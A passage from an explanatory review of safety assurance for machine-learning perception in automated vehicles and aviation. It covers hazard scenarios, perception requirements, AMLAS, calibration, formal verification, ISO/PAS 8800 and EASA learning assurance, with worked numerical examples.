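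A simple calculation shows how a target for the whole vehicle becomes a requirement on the braking system. Suppose that society tolerates 10⁻⁷ collisions with pedestrians per hour, that a car meets a pedestrian in danger once every 1,000 hours, and that an attentive driver prevents nine out of ten collisions when the system fails. If p is the probability that the system fails in such an encounter, then:

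10⁻³ × p × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷, so p = 10⁻³

With a driver there to help, the system is allowed to fail in at most one dangerous encounter in 1,000. Without the driver, the limit becomes one in 10,000, even though the road and the detector are the same, because the machine now makes the whole decision. The requirement would also become ten times as strict if the system drove in a district where pedestrians were in danger ten times as often.

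Like the National Academies, Burton and McDermid favour separate criteria for different scenarios. They think a single rate is not enough, even setting aside the mileage needed to confirm it. They want the industry to standardise the scenario criteria, and they expect the targets to change as more cars enter service and public expectations shift.

### Known and unknown scenarios

The rarest dangers may not appear in the hazard analysis. ISO 21448, the standard on safety of the intended functionality, addresses this problem through triggering conditions, which are circumstances in the environment that turn an insufficiency of the system into hazardous behaviour. The insufficiency may be in performance, as when a camera cannot cope with glare, or in the specification. In the hidden-pedestrian example, the specification omitted hidden areas, and the triggering condition was a person in one of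 them.

The standard sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether the system handles them safely.

| Scenarios | Example for a braking system | What engineers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Known and safe | An adult crosses a dry road in daylight, and the car stops in tests | Enlarge this group and maintain the evidence |
| Known and unsafe | Glare from a low sun hides a pedestrian | Change the design or exclude the conditions from use |
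| Unknown and unsafe | A pedestrian steps out from a hidden area that no one has considered | Search for such scenarios, and argue that those left are unlikely enough |
| Unknown and safe | An unusual vehicle crosses, and the car would stop although nobody has checked | Confirm safety where testing reaches them |

When engineers discover a dangerous scenario, it moves from the unknown group to the known one. This lengthens the list of recorded problems but doesn't make the car more dangerous. Engineers can then act on the problem, for example by adding a radar or disabling the function when the sun is low. Rueß and Burton describe the overall goal as maximizing the known safe area by reducing the known unsafe area and finding as many new unsafe scenarios as the available effort allows.

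For a learned detector, Burton and Herd equate known triggering conditions with inputs known to expose a weakness in the model. Unknown triggering conditions include inputs that developers left out of the training and test data because they considered some feature irrelevant. Unknown conditions can also result from distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data the model receives in use.

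Even in a restricted setting, a systematic search can find many system limitations and the conditions that trigger them. *AV-SLAF* combines descriptions of operating scenarios with a model of a vehicle's internal modules, and its case study of autonomous port vehicles identified 84 pairs of a limitation and a triggering condition. This number does not measure how many pairs the search missed.

Burton and McDermid see this as the weak point of ISO 21448. The standard requires an argument that the remaining unknown conditions are sufficiently unlikely, but it gives no guidance on setting a numerical criterion for "sufficiently". Engineers can easily predict that poor light will affect a camera, but dangerous combinations of the environment's state and the system's own state are much harder, and perhaps impossible, to predict.

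### Deriving the requirement on perception

Engineers still have to turn these results into a requirement that a detector can pass or fail. Rueß and Burton describe a braking system as a loop in which perception converts sensor data into a description of the surroundings and a controller acts on that description. Let S be the set of safe states, here all the situations in which the car can still avoid a collision. The safety goal for emergency braking, EB, is:

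EB(S) ⊆ S

In other words, whenever the system acts in a safe state, the result is another safe state. To find out what perception must contribute, they use an idea from program verification. The weakest precondition is the least demanding condition that still guarantees a result. Here, wp(controller)(S) is the set of all descriptions from which the controller's actions keep the car in S. Perception must therefore satisfy:

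(∀x ∈ S) perception(x) ∈ wp(controller)(S)

The symbol ∀ means "for all" and ∈ means "is in". For every safe situation x, perception must produce a description that leads the controller to keep the car safe. A stricter requirement would also work, but perception would have to be more accurate than is necessary for safety.

Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h on a dry road takes 0.3 seconds to react and then slows by 7 metres per second every second. It covers about 4 metres before the brakes act and 14 metres while braking, so a pedestrian in its path must be at least 18 metres away when the system reacts. Suppose also that the controller brakes fully once perception reports a pedestrian in the path at 20 metres or less. By the time a pedestrian is 18 metres away, perception must then report that person at a distance of no more than 20 metres, so it can overstate the distance by up to 2 metres.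 It does not need to distinguish a child from an adult, because the controller brakes for both.

The formula implies, but does not state, that engineers must judge each description against the situation that produced it. "No pedestrian" is a safe description of an empty road but not of a road with a person 18 metres ahead. If engineers judged the description alone, a detector that always reported an empty road would pass.

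This derivation allows separate teams to develop the detector and the controller. If a new controller is safe with every description that was safe for the old one, the team can keep its earlier analysis of the detector. If only collisions with pedestrians count as unsafe, a controller that brakes at 25 metres meets this condition, but one that waits until 19 metres does not. (Rueß and Burton print the corresponding set inclusion in reverse, which would wrongly allow the 19-metre controller.) However, a car that brakes at 25 metres will brake more often for people who are in no danger, and a full definition of S must cover that hazard too.

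The definition of S also depends on assumptions about people. If someone steps out 10 metres ahead of the car at 50 km/h, braking cannot prevent a collision, however good the detector is. Engineers must either assume a limit on how suddenly pedestrians appear or make the car slow down beside parked vehicles. At 30 km/h, the same car can stop in about 7.5 metres. Choosing between these options is part of the task, and the choice determines how good the detector must be.

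Burton and Herd start with a contract under which the model's output must satisfy certain guarantees whenever the input satisfies certain assumptions. Because a learned detector will not meet a requirement that allows no exceptions, they then accept a limited probability of failure, weighted by how often each input occurs in the operational design domain. With the figures used earlier, the whole braking system could fail in one dangerous encounter in 1,000, and the detector would get a share of that allowance.

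The calculation is far harder in real traffic than for one pedestrian at one distance. In 2022, Rueß and Burton wrote that the approach still needed suitable simplified models of the environment, and that researchers had derived such conditions for neural networks only in special cases.

### Fallbacks and monitoring

Because some failures will remain, the design needs a fallback. Rueß and Burton describe an architecture that pairs an AI-based controller with a simpler, safe controller. A monitor checks each action the AI-based controller proposes, and a switch transfers control to the safe controller if the action would break a safety rule. Engineers build the monitor and the switch with traditional methods so that safety no longer depends on the AI component.

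Emergency braking shows the limits of this design. The monitor must determine whether braking is justified, so it needs its own information about the road, perhaps from a radar. The system also has no action that is always safe. A slow delivery robot can usually stop safely when its sensors disagree, but a car that brakes hard on a fast road creates a hazard.

Other fallbacks apply when a vehicle leaves its operational design domain, for instance because of a sudden rainstorm. McDermid and colleagues devote a separate phase of their process to this because they consider it unrealistic to assume that a system will always stay within its intended conditions. Handing control to a person may be infeasible or unethical, so the system may have to reach a safe state alone, for example by stopping at the side of the road. Burton and McDermid add that a system needs both protection against known conditions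 and the ability to cope with events that nobody foresaw.

Monitoring in service provides evidence about such events. Burton and McDermid recommend that manufacturers define risk indicators before deployment and compare them with observations afterwards. They draw on a proposal by the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to separate approval before deployment from supervision in use. A manufacturer would explain how its car achieves safety and supply evidence, and a regulator would later check whether the accident rate exceeds the target. Nolte and colleagues add that in severe cases the operator must be able to ground the whole fleet until engineers fix the problem.

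The regulator's data could also help to locate the source of a failure. If only one manufacturer's vehicles have more accidents than the target allows, the regulator might work with that company to improve them. Burton and McDermid suggest that if every make has the same problem, the regulator might blame the specification and revise the technical rules. This is a version of the comparison between methods in the previous section and has the same weakness, because manufacturers that buy detectors from one supplier could all share a flaw in the technique.

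### Causal models of the environment

A list of scenarios does not by itself show how conditions depend on one another. Suppose the detector recognises pedestrians at 40 metres in clear weather but at only 25 metres in heavy rain. On a wet road, the car from the earlier example slows by only 4 metres per second every second, so stopping from 50 km/h takes about 28 metres instead of 18.

| | Dry road: 18 metres to stop | Wet road: 28 metres to stop |
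|---|---|---|
| **Clear view: detection at 40 metres** | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| **Poor view: detection at 25 metres** | Stops in time | Does not stop in time |

The car is safe if only one condition worsens, but heavy rain worsens both. If it rains heavily 5% of the time and engineers treat the two conditions as independent, they will expect the dangerous combination 0.25% of the time. It will actually occur 5% of the time, 20 times as often as they expect.

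A structural causal model records such dependencies as equations, each giving a variable's value in terms of its direct causes and a random component. Engineers can set one variable by hand and calculate the consequences. In the example, rain causes both poor visibility and low friction, and speed and friction together determine the stopping distance. Setting the speed to 40 km/h reduces the stopping distance on the wet road to about 19 metres, which is within the detection range. *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) examined reduced road friction in detail and used the causal relations to consider what data engineers should collect on the road and in simulation.

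In *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2026) extend the idea to a description of all the circumstances in which a system can operate safely. Their models cover the environment, the context and the system's own condition, and combine explicit rules with probabilities and causal dependencies. People can read the models, and a computer can check them. The researchers propose using them to trace hazards, pass requirements down to components, and monitor the system while it runs. They illustrate the method with automated driving but intend it for any safety-critical field.

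*What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026), a June blog post, explains why a safety argument needs more than an accurate predictive model. Such a model may learn that poor visibility goes with a higher risk of collision, but the argument must establish how safety changes when visibility itself falls. For example, human drivers slow down in fog, so accident records might show only a modest increase in risk. A prediction from those records would be too optimistic for an automated car that kept its speed.

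Zou and colleagues present their causal models as a way to close the semantic gap in defining safety requirements. That is a strong claim, because a causal model contains only the variables and links that someone thought to include. If nobody connects rain with reflections from the road surface, the model will not reveal a hazard that those reflections cause. Burton and McDermid raise the general problem that the chosen model of a system and its environment limits which failures analysts can predict.

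### Restricting use and widening it

The main objection to the programme is that if nobody can completely describe an open environment, every domain definition, hazard list and causal model will be incomplete. The methods can reduce the semantic gap but cannot close it. More data do not remove the objection either. Rueß and Burton compare the industry's large collections of driving scenarios to trying to build a "digital rail". They consider the approach expensive and see no clear way to tell when a collection covers enough of what can happen.

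Defenders of the task-based view can accept this and reply that a system does not have to operate everywhere. Burton and colleagues describe cars that drive themselves only on certain stretches of motorway, in limited weather conditions and without overtaking, or only in parts of a city for which detailed maps and test data exist. Developers can relax these limits as evidence accumulates and the technology improves. The safety case then covers only conditions limited enough to study, and developers revise it whenever they expand those conditions.

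*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* applies the same reply to general AI models that handle text, images and other data. Without a defined operating domain, such a model has too many possible uses for its risk to be evaluated. The paper therefore proposes assessing risk separately for each intended use, instead of first trying to cover every conceivable task.

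Burton and colleagues acknowledge that restriction has drawbacks. A car that works only on dry motorways does less than its developers intended and prevents no accidents elsewhere. Restricting AI Clinician's inputs simplifies the problem but also removes the information that would reveal that a patient has too much fluid in their body. Rueß and Burton are more critical. They argue that reducing AI systems to what traditional methods can handle works only for a small class of systems and gives up the autonomy and continued learning that are the point of using AI.

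Gradually widening a system's operating limits also depends on evidence that may not apply to the new conditions. Millions of safe kilometres in dry weather are weak evidence of safety in snow. Burton and McDermid warn that varied operating conditions make it hard to extrapolate from tests, and that changes in the environment make past data an unreliable guide to future risk. Each extension therefore brings new unknown scenarios and needs its own evidence, while some unknown scenarios remain within the original limits.

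The car must also detect when it has reached those limits. A map and a positioning system can enforce a geographical boundary fairly well. Detecting that fog has become too thick is itself a perception task, and so is rejecting unfamiliar objects, which SMIRK does with its second learned model. When a learned model performs these tasks, the safety of the restriction depends partly on the technique.

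## The view that the technique brings problems of its own

Suppose engineers have done everything the task-based view requires. The braking system works only in daylight on a few well-mapped streets, the hazard list is thorough, and the detector has a clear requirement to meet. They still cannot check a trained network against that requirement by reading it, as they could with hand-written code. People who stress the technique argue that learned models make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes, and that the methods engineers normally use to find mistakes do not work on these models. They do not claim that hand-written rules would find more pedestrians, and such rules would probably find fewer.

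One of these methods is code review, in which a reviewer who reads a rule such as "ignore objects less than one metre tall" can see that it will ignore small children. Coverage testing measures what share of a program's lines and branches the tests have executed, which reveals untested branches. A typical image network performs the same sequence of calculations on every image, so testing it on a single photograph brings coverage close to 100%. Traceability links each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. An engineer can check whether a hand-written detector has a rule for people in wheelchairs, but nobody can point to the numbers in a network that make it detect them.

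Engineers outside the car industry report the same difficulty. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), aviation standards such as the software standard DO-178 are insufficient for AI-based systems because AI development starts from data instead of requirements. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which appears on the website of the UK's nuclear regulator, lists data-driven behaviour, a different lifecycle and unexpected behaviour among the challenges for assurance.

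### Five properties of learned models

**Opacity** makes it hard to learn from a failure. Suppose a detector misses a woman in a long grey coat in front of a grey wall. The low contrast may have caused the miss, or the coat may have hidden the outline of her legs. If the detector were hand-written, an engineer could find the rule that rejected her and work out whom else it would reject. An engineer can record every multiplication in a network, but this produces millions of numbers, none of which stands for a coat or a leg. The team therefore can't tell whether the miss was a rare accident or the first of many similar ones. Large hand-written programs are also hard to understand, but engineers can usually read them one part at a time.

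**Shortcuts** are accidental correlations that a model uses in place of the feature its developers intended, as when the network in the earlier example took snow as evidence of a bear. If 95% of the pedestrians in a braking system's training images are on zebra crossings, the stripes help to predict a pedestrian, and the system will learn to use them. Test images from the same streets will not expose the problem. Suppose the detector finds 98% of the pedestrians on crossings and 60% of the others. On 1,000 test images with the same mixture, it finds 931 + 30 = 961 pedestrians, a high score of 96.1%, even though it misses two in five of those who are not on crossings.

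**Neglect of rare cases** follows from training that minimises the average error. Suppose 100 of 100,000 training images show a person in a wheelchair. A change to the network that reduces the error rate on the other images from 2.0% to 1.8% removes about 200 errors. Even if it also makes the network miss all 100 wheelchair users, total errors fall, so the training algorithm will favour the change. Developers can give the rare images more weight, but only if they know which group needs it.

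**Unreliable confidence scores** are a problem when other components depend on them. The last step of a typical classifier converts its raw scores into numbers that add up to 1 and look like probabilities, but nothing in this step ensures that answers with a score of 0.95 are right 95% of the time. Training also keeps rewarding higher scores on images the network already classifies correctly, which tends to make a large network overconfident on new ones. Suppose a car uses its radar only when the camera network's confidence is below 0.9. If answers scored 0.95 are right only 85% of the time, many wrong answers will never be checked against the radar. Unfamiliar objects cause similar trouble, because a network trained to classify only cars, cyclists and pedestrians has to divide its confidence among those three even when the image shows a horse.

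Retraining can change a network's behaviour unintentionally. A programmer who corrects one function can usually identify which other functions depend on it, but when developers retrain a network with extra images of wheelchair users, any of its parameters may change. Suppose the old network made 200 errors on 10,000 test images and the new one makes 150. The new network may have corrected 110 of the old errors and introduced 60 new ones, some of them on pedestrians the old network had always detected. Evidence about the old network therefore may not apply to the new one.

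These properties don't affect all learned models equally. A model that adds up five weighted measurements is easy to read, and its confidence scores may be reliable. But it can still rely on a shortcut if one of the measurements happens to correlate with the answer, and it will favour common cases if its developers minimise average error.

### The stages of AMLAS

If the usual methods fail, developers need other grounds for confidence. One widely used approach is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), developed at the University of York. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides it into six stages that run alongside development. Each stage comes with an argument pattern, a template for part of the safety case that developers complete with their own claims and evidence.

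| Stage | What developers must justify | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component has the right safety requirements | Hazard analysis, and descriptions of the system and its environment |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable targets for the model capture those requirements | Expert review or simulation |
| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Records of how the team produced the data, and checks on each property |
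| 4. Learning | The type of model and the way of training it are suitable | A log of development decisions, and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its targets on data its developers have not used | Independent tests, and formal proofs where feasible |
| 6. Deployment | The model still meets its requirements inside the real system | Integration tests, a log of assumptions, and monitoring |

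Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a car that must recognise stop signs. The first stage does not depend on any technique. Engineers derive three requirements from the camera's frame rate, the car's speed and its braking distance. The detector must find a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames, have less than a 1% chance per frame of reporting a sign that does not exist, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

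The context matters for the second figure because, at ten frames per second, a 1% rate produces a false stop sign every ten seconds on average. The component that decides when to brake must therefore wait for a detection in several frames. If it waited for three in a row and the errors were independent, false stops would occur only about once in 28 hours. But consecutive frames look alike, so an advertising board that fools the detector once will probably fool it again.

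In the second stage, developers turn these requirements into targets they can test on a model. The example uses mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its reports are correct and how well its boxes fit the signs. The score must stay at or above 0.90 as rain, fog, glare, ambient light, damage to the sign and partial obstruction vary. Paterson and colleagues warn that a single number can rarely represent safe performance. A detector might reach 0.90 with very few false reports but too many misses, so developers must also show that a model meeting the target satisfies all three original requirements.

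The third stage treats the data as a way of encoding the requirements. The example requires images of every viable combination of the listed conditions. Each of the six conditions has three or four levels, giving up to 1,728 combinations, so 100 images of each would mean up to 172,800 images of stop signs. The team finds too few images with heavy rain and adds synthetic ones. It also has to search images from Germany for signs that do not occur on UK roads. A hand-written detector would largely avoid these problems, although its test images would need similar checks.

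Training usually produces many models that meet the targets. In the fourth stage, developers choose one by comparing the harm from a missed sign with the harm from a false one, and they record their reason. In the fifth stage, a separate team tests the model on images the developers have never seen. Paterson and colleagues want this team to think like adversaries and include more hard cases than would normally occur, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

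The sixth stage covers changes after testing. A car's computer may need a smaller version of the model that stores its numbers less precisely. This version can give different answers, so the team must repeat its tests on the car's hardware, and again after each update. Monitoring continues in service because people may discover new hazards. When clinicians used a system for diagnosing prostate cancer, its developers found that it could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the diseased tissue, a hazard their original analysis had not included.

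Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS when they built SMIRK's safety case, and other teams have applied it to AI Clinician and a wildfire alarm. These projects show that people can carry out the process, but they don't compare systems built with and without AMLAS, so they don't estimate how much harm it prevents. Paterson and colleagues also identify several open questions, including how to define precise safety metrics and how to justify the required properties of the data. AMLAS mainly covers supervised learning, so it still needs to be adapted for models that learn by trial and error, such as AI Clinician.

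### Testing for shortcuts

An ordinary test set often contains the same accidental correlations as the training data, so testers have to break them deliberately. For the zebra crossing, they can collect images of all four combinations of pedestrians and crossings. A detector that relies on the stripes might report a pedestrian at these rates:

| | On a crossing | Away from a crossing |
|---|---|---|
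| **Pedestrian present** | 98% | 60% |
| **No pedestrian** | 7% | 0.5% |

If the stripes had no influence, and the images were otherwise alike, the two columns would be roughly equal. But people away from crossings may also be farther from the camera or in poorer light. Testers can separate these explanations by digitally removing only the stripes from a photograph. If the detector then misses the pedestrian, the edit caused the miss. The editing software may have left visible traces, so testers should also edit a similar patch of plain road and check that this has no effect.

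Another method produces a map that colours each pixel by its estimated influence on the answer. A map that highlights the stripes instead of the person gives testers a reason to investigate, but different ways of calculating the influence can produce different maps. All these tests work best when somebody already suspects a particular shortcut. Developers can also group the model's errors and look for what the images have in common, although a shortcut that works throughout the available data won't cause any errors there.

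### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. To measure this, testers sort its answers into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

Here N is the total number of answers, n_g is the number in group g, and Σ means that testers add up the results for all groups. Suppose that a detector gives 1,000 answers:

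| Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 98% | 93% | 5 points | 3.0 points |
| 300 | 85% | 80% | 5 points | 1.5 points |
| 100 | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 0 points |

The ECE is 4.5 percentage points. Developers can often reduce it with temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by one constant before the network converts them into confidences. They choose the constant using separate data. This lowers the confidences without changing which answer ranks first.

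A low ECE can hide dangerous differences in calibration between conditions. Suppose that 80% of the answers with 90% confidence come from dry weather and are right 95% of the time, while the other 20% come from rain and are right 70% of the time. The overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, so the group appears perfectly calibrated, but a car that acts on any answer with confidence above 85% will make too many mistakes in the rain. Testers therefore need to measure calibration separately in the conditions that matter, and measure it again when conditions change. A well-calibrated model can also be useless. If 10% of images contain a pedestrian, a model that assigns every image a probability of 10% is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a pedestrian from an empty road.

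### What formal verification proves

A test checks one input at a time, whereas formal verification uses mathematics to prove a statement about every input in a defined set. For networks, the usual statement is local robustness. Let f(x) be the network's answer for image x, and let ε be the largest change that a tester allows in any pixel. The network is locally robust at x if:

f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ that differs from x by at most ε in each pixel

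A toy network shows how such a proof works. It has one input x, the brightness of a patch on a scale from 0 to 1, and two internal units:

h₁ = max(0, 2x − 1)

h₂ = max(0, 1 − 2x)

The network's score is s = 0.3 − h₁ − h₂, and it reports a pedestrian if s is positive. At x = 0.5 both units are zero, so s = 0.3 and it reports a pedestrian. The question is whether changing the brightness by up to 0.1 could reverse this answer.

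For x between 0.4 and 0.6, each unit lies between 0 and 0.2. A fast method combines the worst value of each unit, which gives a lower bound on s of 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1, so it cannot prove robustness. But the two units are never positive together, because h₁ is positive only when x is above 0.5 and h₂ only when x is below 0.5. If the verifier splits the range at 0.5, only one unit can be positive in each half, and s is at least 0.1 in both. This proves that the answer stays the same for every brightness between 0.4 and 0.6, including values that no one tests.

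The splitting stops the method from scaling. Each unit of this kind can be on or off, so n units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, which is more than 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Verification tools can rule out most cases without examining them, which made proofs possible for the small ACAS Xu networks that help aircraft avoid collisions, but image networks can have millions of units. The fast method can handle larger networks, but its ranges tend to widen from layer to layer until they no longer rule out any answer. Paterson and colleagues conclude that current techniques do not scale to the networks used in many industrial applications.

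Even a successful proof of local robustness covers less than the name suggests. It guarantees only that the network's answer stays the same for all images within ε of the original, so if the network misses a pedestrian in the original, it will also miss that person in the others. A proof for 10,000 images does not cover other scenes. If the network does detect the pedestrian, the proof guarantees that faint pixel changes within ε will not change that, but limits on individual pixels do not correspond well to real changes such as fog.

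Paterson and colleagues describe a tool called DeepCert that addresses the last problem with a mathematical model of fog. In their illustration, the stop-sign detector meets its target up to a fog level of 0.5. If the car never drives in thicker fog, this result supports the claim that the detector is robust enough. Engineers still need evidence that the mathematical fog resembles real fog and that the verified network matches the one in the car. Formal verification can thus restore some of the rigour that code review used to provide, but only for properties that someone can express precisely.

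### How much confidence a test score deserves

Most evidence about a large network comes from tests, and the strength of that evidence depends on the quality of the test data. Suppose a detector must find at least 98% of the relevant objects (a recall of 98%), and it passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, a recall of 99.5%. If the labels were perfect and the tests were a random sample of real use, the 95% lower confidence bound would be about 99.4%, leaving little doubt that the detector meets the requirement.

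But some labels may be wrong, and the images may not represent the conditions in which the model will work. Allowing for these doubts might lower the estimate to 98.76%. That is still above the target, but the lower confidence bound could fall below 98%. The evidence would then no longer support the claim with enough confidence, even though the model and its number of errors would be the same.

Subjective logic, a method for calculating with incomplete evidence, shows how a small doubt can have such a large effect. It divides the weight of evidence into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, give the standard formulas. For r successes and s failures, with the usual setting for a yes-or-no question, they are:

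belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

With 40,000 tests, uncertainty is only 0.005%. Now suppose that the developers assign 1.5% of the total weight to doubts about the data. If they have no other information about this part, they count half of it as success:

0.985 × 99.5% + 0.015 × 50% = 98.76%

This is the lower estimate given above, though other combinations of doubts could produce it. By the formula for uncertainty, the developers would have an uncertainty of 1.5% after only about 131 trustworthy tests. With so few tests, the range of plausible values is wide, and the 95% lower bound is about 97%.

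Testing more images from the same source, even 400,000 of them, would hardly raise the bound, because the 1.5% doubt concerns the source and would remain. If the team instead checked its labels and sampling and could justify reducing the doubt to 0.5%, the bound would rise to about 98.4% and the model would meet the target.

It is hard to justify how much uncertainty to add. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) applies the same kind of adjustment to a detector that found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. With a sample this large, the uncertainty is only 0.08%, but the method adds more because developers may know too little about the quality of the data set. They could measure label errors by relabelling a random sample, but how well the data represent future conditions is partly a matter of judgement. The calculation requires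 developers to state that judgement where others can challenge it, though the judgement may still be wrong.

### ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles

The main document on such evidence for road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024. It builds on the two older standards described earlier, adapting ISO 26262 to malfunctions of an AI system and extending ISO 21448 to hazards that arise when a system performs inadequately without malfunctioning.

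The ISO document adds a model of how errors in AI systems arise, which engineers use to derive safety requirements and measures to reduce risk. It describes a lifecycle for AI systems and a separate one for data sets, which includes a safety analysis of the data. It also covers safety arguments, the choice of metrics and thresholds, confidence in the software used for training, and the approval of retrained models. Conventional software standards give little guidance on most of these subjects.

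One of ISO's examples supports the view that the technique needs separate treatment. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise the engine's performance, but ISO 21448 does not, because it covers functions that depend on understanding the vehicle's surroundings. An engine controller does not have to recognise pedestrians or cope with an open road, so the reason for the additional guidance is the use of AI.

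The document leaves hazard analysis to the engineers of the whole vehicle. It also sets no detailed requirements for how an AI system must perform, because ISO considers this impossible given the range of applications and how fast the technology changes. Each project has to build its own argument, so two manufacturers can both follow the document and accept different levels of evidence. By mid-2026, ISO had marked the first edition for revision.

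### Learning assurance in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency uses the term "learning assurance" for the corresponding work on aircraft and air traffic systems. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, defines this as the planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise to new data, and be robust.

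In conventional aviation software, confidence comes mainly from tracing requirements down to the design. EASA keeps this approach for the whole system but considers it unsuitable for the parts that learn. For those parts, the evidence must cover the correctness and representativeness of the data, the training process, and the performance of the trained model. EASA calls the process W-shaped because the steps for data and training add a second V to the usual one. It also accepts that engineers may not always be able to open the "AI black box", so its framework includes separate measures to contain the remaining risk.

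EASA's concept paper restricts the technique as well as the task. Aviation assigns software a development assurance level from A to E, with A for failures that have the worst consequences. EASA says it will initially accept components based on supervised learning only if they contain nothing at level A or B, because there is too little experience and some methods for showing compliance do not yet exist. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, it will accept only level D. Conventional software can perform functions at level A, so a regulator may reject a learned component for a job it would let hand-written code do. The restriction reflects the available evidence and does not show that learned components would fail more often.

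This guidance is not yet binding. EASA proposed its first specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act (EASA, 2026). It intends them to support AI in certain areas of aviation now and provide a framework for others later. In *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, Ryan (2026) reported in September that the comment period had closed in March and that the agency had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

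The technical guidance is also still changing. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. It also covers operations in which the human user is remote or absent. Including symbolic AI makes it less clear where the special treatment should begin, because explicit rules do not share all the weaknesses of trained networks.

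### Whether better model scores reduce harm

Critics can accept that these methods improve a model and still doubt that they make the system safer. Suppose better training raises a detector's recall from 97% to 98%, but all the extra pedestrians it finds are more than 50 metres away. The controller in the earlier example brakes at 20 metres, so the improvement prevents no collisions. Temperature scaling can reduce calibration error without changing the top-ranked answer, so it has no effect on a controller that uses only that answer. A network may also become less accurate on ordinary images while becoming more robust to faint pixel changes that never occur on the road.

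The objection is sound when developers choose metrics because they are easy to measure. Paterson and colleagues make the related complaint that people often ask about the safety of the technology instead of the whole system. They respond by tracing each target for the model back to a hazard. For stop signs, the 80-metre range comes from the distance the car needs to stop, so detecting more signs beyond that range would not count towards the requirement.

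In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), engineers at the chip company Qualcomm, trace the link in the other direction, from a model's error to a hazard. They consider a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable motorways. A learned perception component checks whether the road is suitable. If it wrongly approves a road, the system may switch on and the driver may let go of the wheel when the car still needs manual steering.

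A conventional analysis under ISO 26262 gave this function the lowest classification, which carries no special safety requirements, because the driver remains responsible. The analysis under ISO 21448 showed that the same situation could cause severe injuries and that drivers might not always be able to prevent them. Abbaspour and colleagues then traced one possible cause to a hidden problem in what the model had learned. The relevant metric is therefore how often the model approves an unsuitable road, a rate that could be too high even if overall accuracy were excellent. Abbaspour and colleagues also require different kinds of sensing to confirm that the car is within its permitted area. The example explains how a model's weakness could lead to harm but does not measure the risk. They assume that the risk exceeds the acceptable level in order to show what engineers should do next.

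Developers can also include the link when they calculate confidence. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables connected by conditional probabilities. The network combines a fault tree, which shows how smaller failures lead to a hazard, with evidence about how suitable the data is, how robust the model is and how much the tests cover. A weakness in the data then lowers confidence in the safety claims that depend on that data.

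Herd and colleagues deal with the fact that a model's failure rate varies with the conditions. They divide the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night, and estimate a failure probability for each one. They then weight these probabilities by how often the situations occur:

overall failure probability = Σ P(situation) × P(failure in that situation)

The weights matter if, for example, a detector's test images come mostly from dry days but many dangerous encounters happen at night or in rain.

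| Situation | Share of test images | Share of dangerous encounters | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 95% | 70% | 0.1% |
| Dry night | 4% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Rainy night | 1% | 10% | 4.0% |

The detector misses 0.155% of pedestrians in the test set but 0.57% of those in dangerous encounters. Halving the miss rate on dry days removes 31% of the misses in the test set but only 6% of those in dangerous encounters. Halving it on rainy nights removes 13% of the misses in the test set but 35% of those in dangerous encounters. A team that relied on the test score would therefore choose to improve detection on dry days, even though improving it on rainy nights would prevent more misses in dangerous encounters.

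A manufacturer can update the estimates with data from the road by running a detector in shadow mode, where it processes real images but does not control the car, and counting its successes and failures. If the estimated probability of rain is 80%, a failure counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather. Herd and colleagues tested the method on an object detector trained on driving images. For detecting people, the method revealed weak performance in particular situations and gaps in the data that a single overall failure rate had hidden.

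The method assumes that the failure probability is roughly constant within each situation, which becomes more plausible as engineers define the situations more narrowly. But narrower situations contain fewer examples, so the estimates become less certain. Herd and colleagues also evaluated only one component at a time and left combinations of components for future work. A missed pedestrian leads to a collision only if the radar, the controller and the driver also fail to prevent it, so the detector's failure rate, however carefully weighted, does not measure how often harm occurs.

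## The view that the two cannot be assured separately

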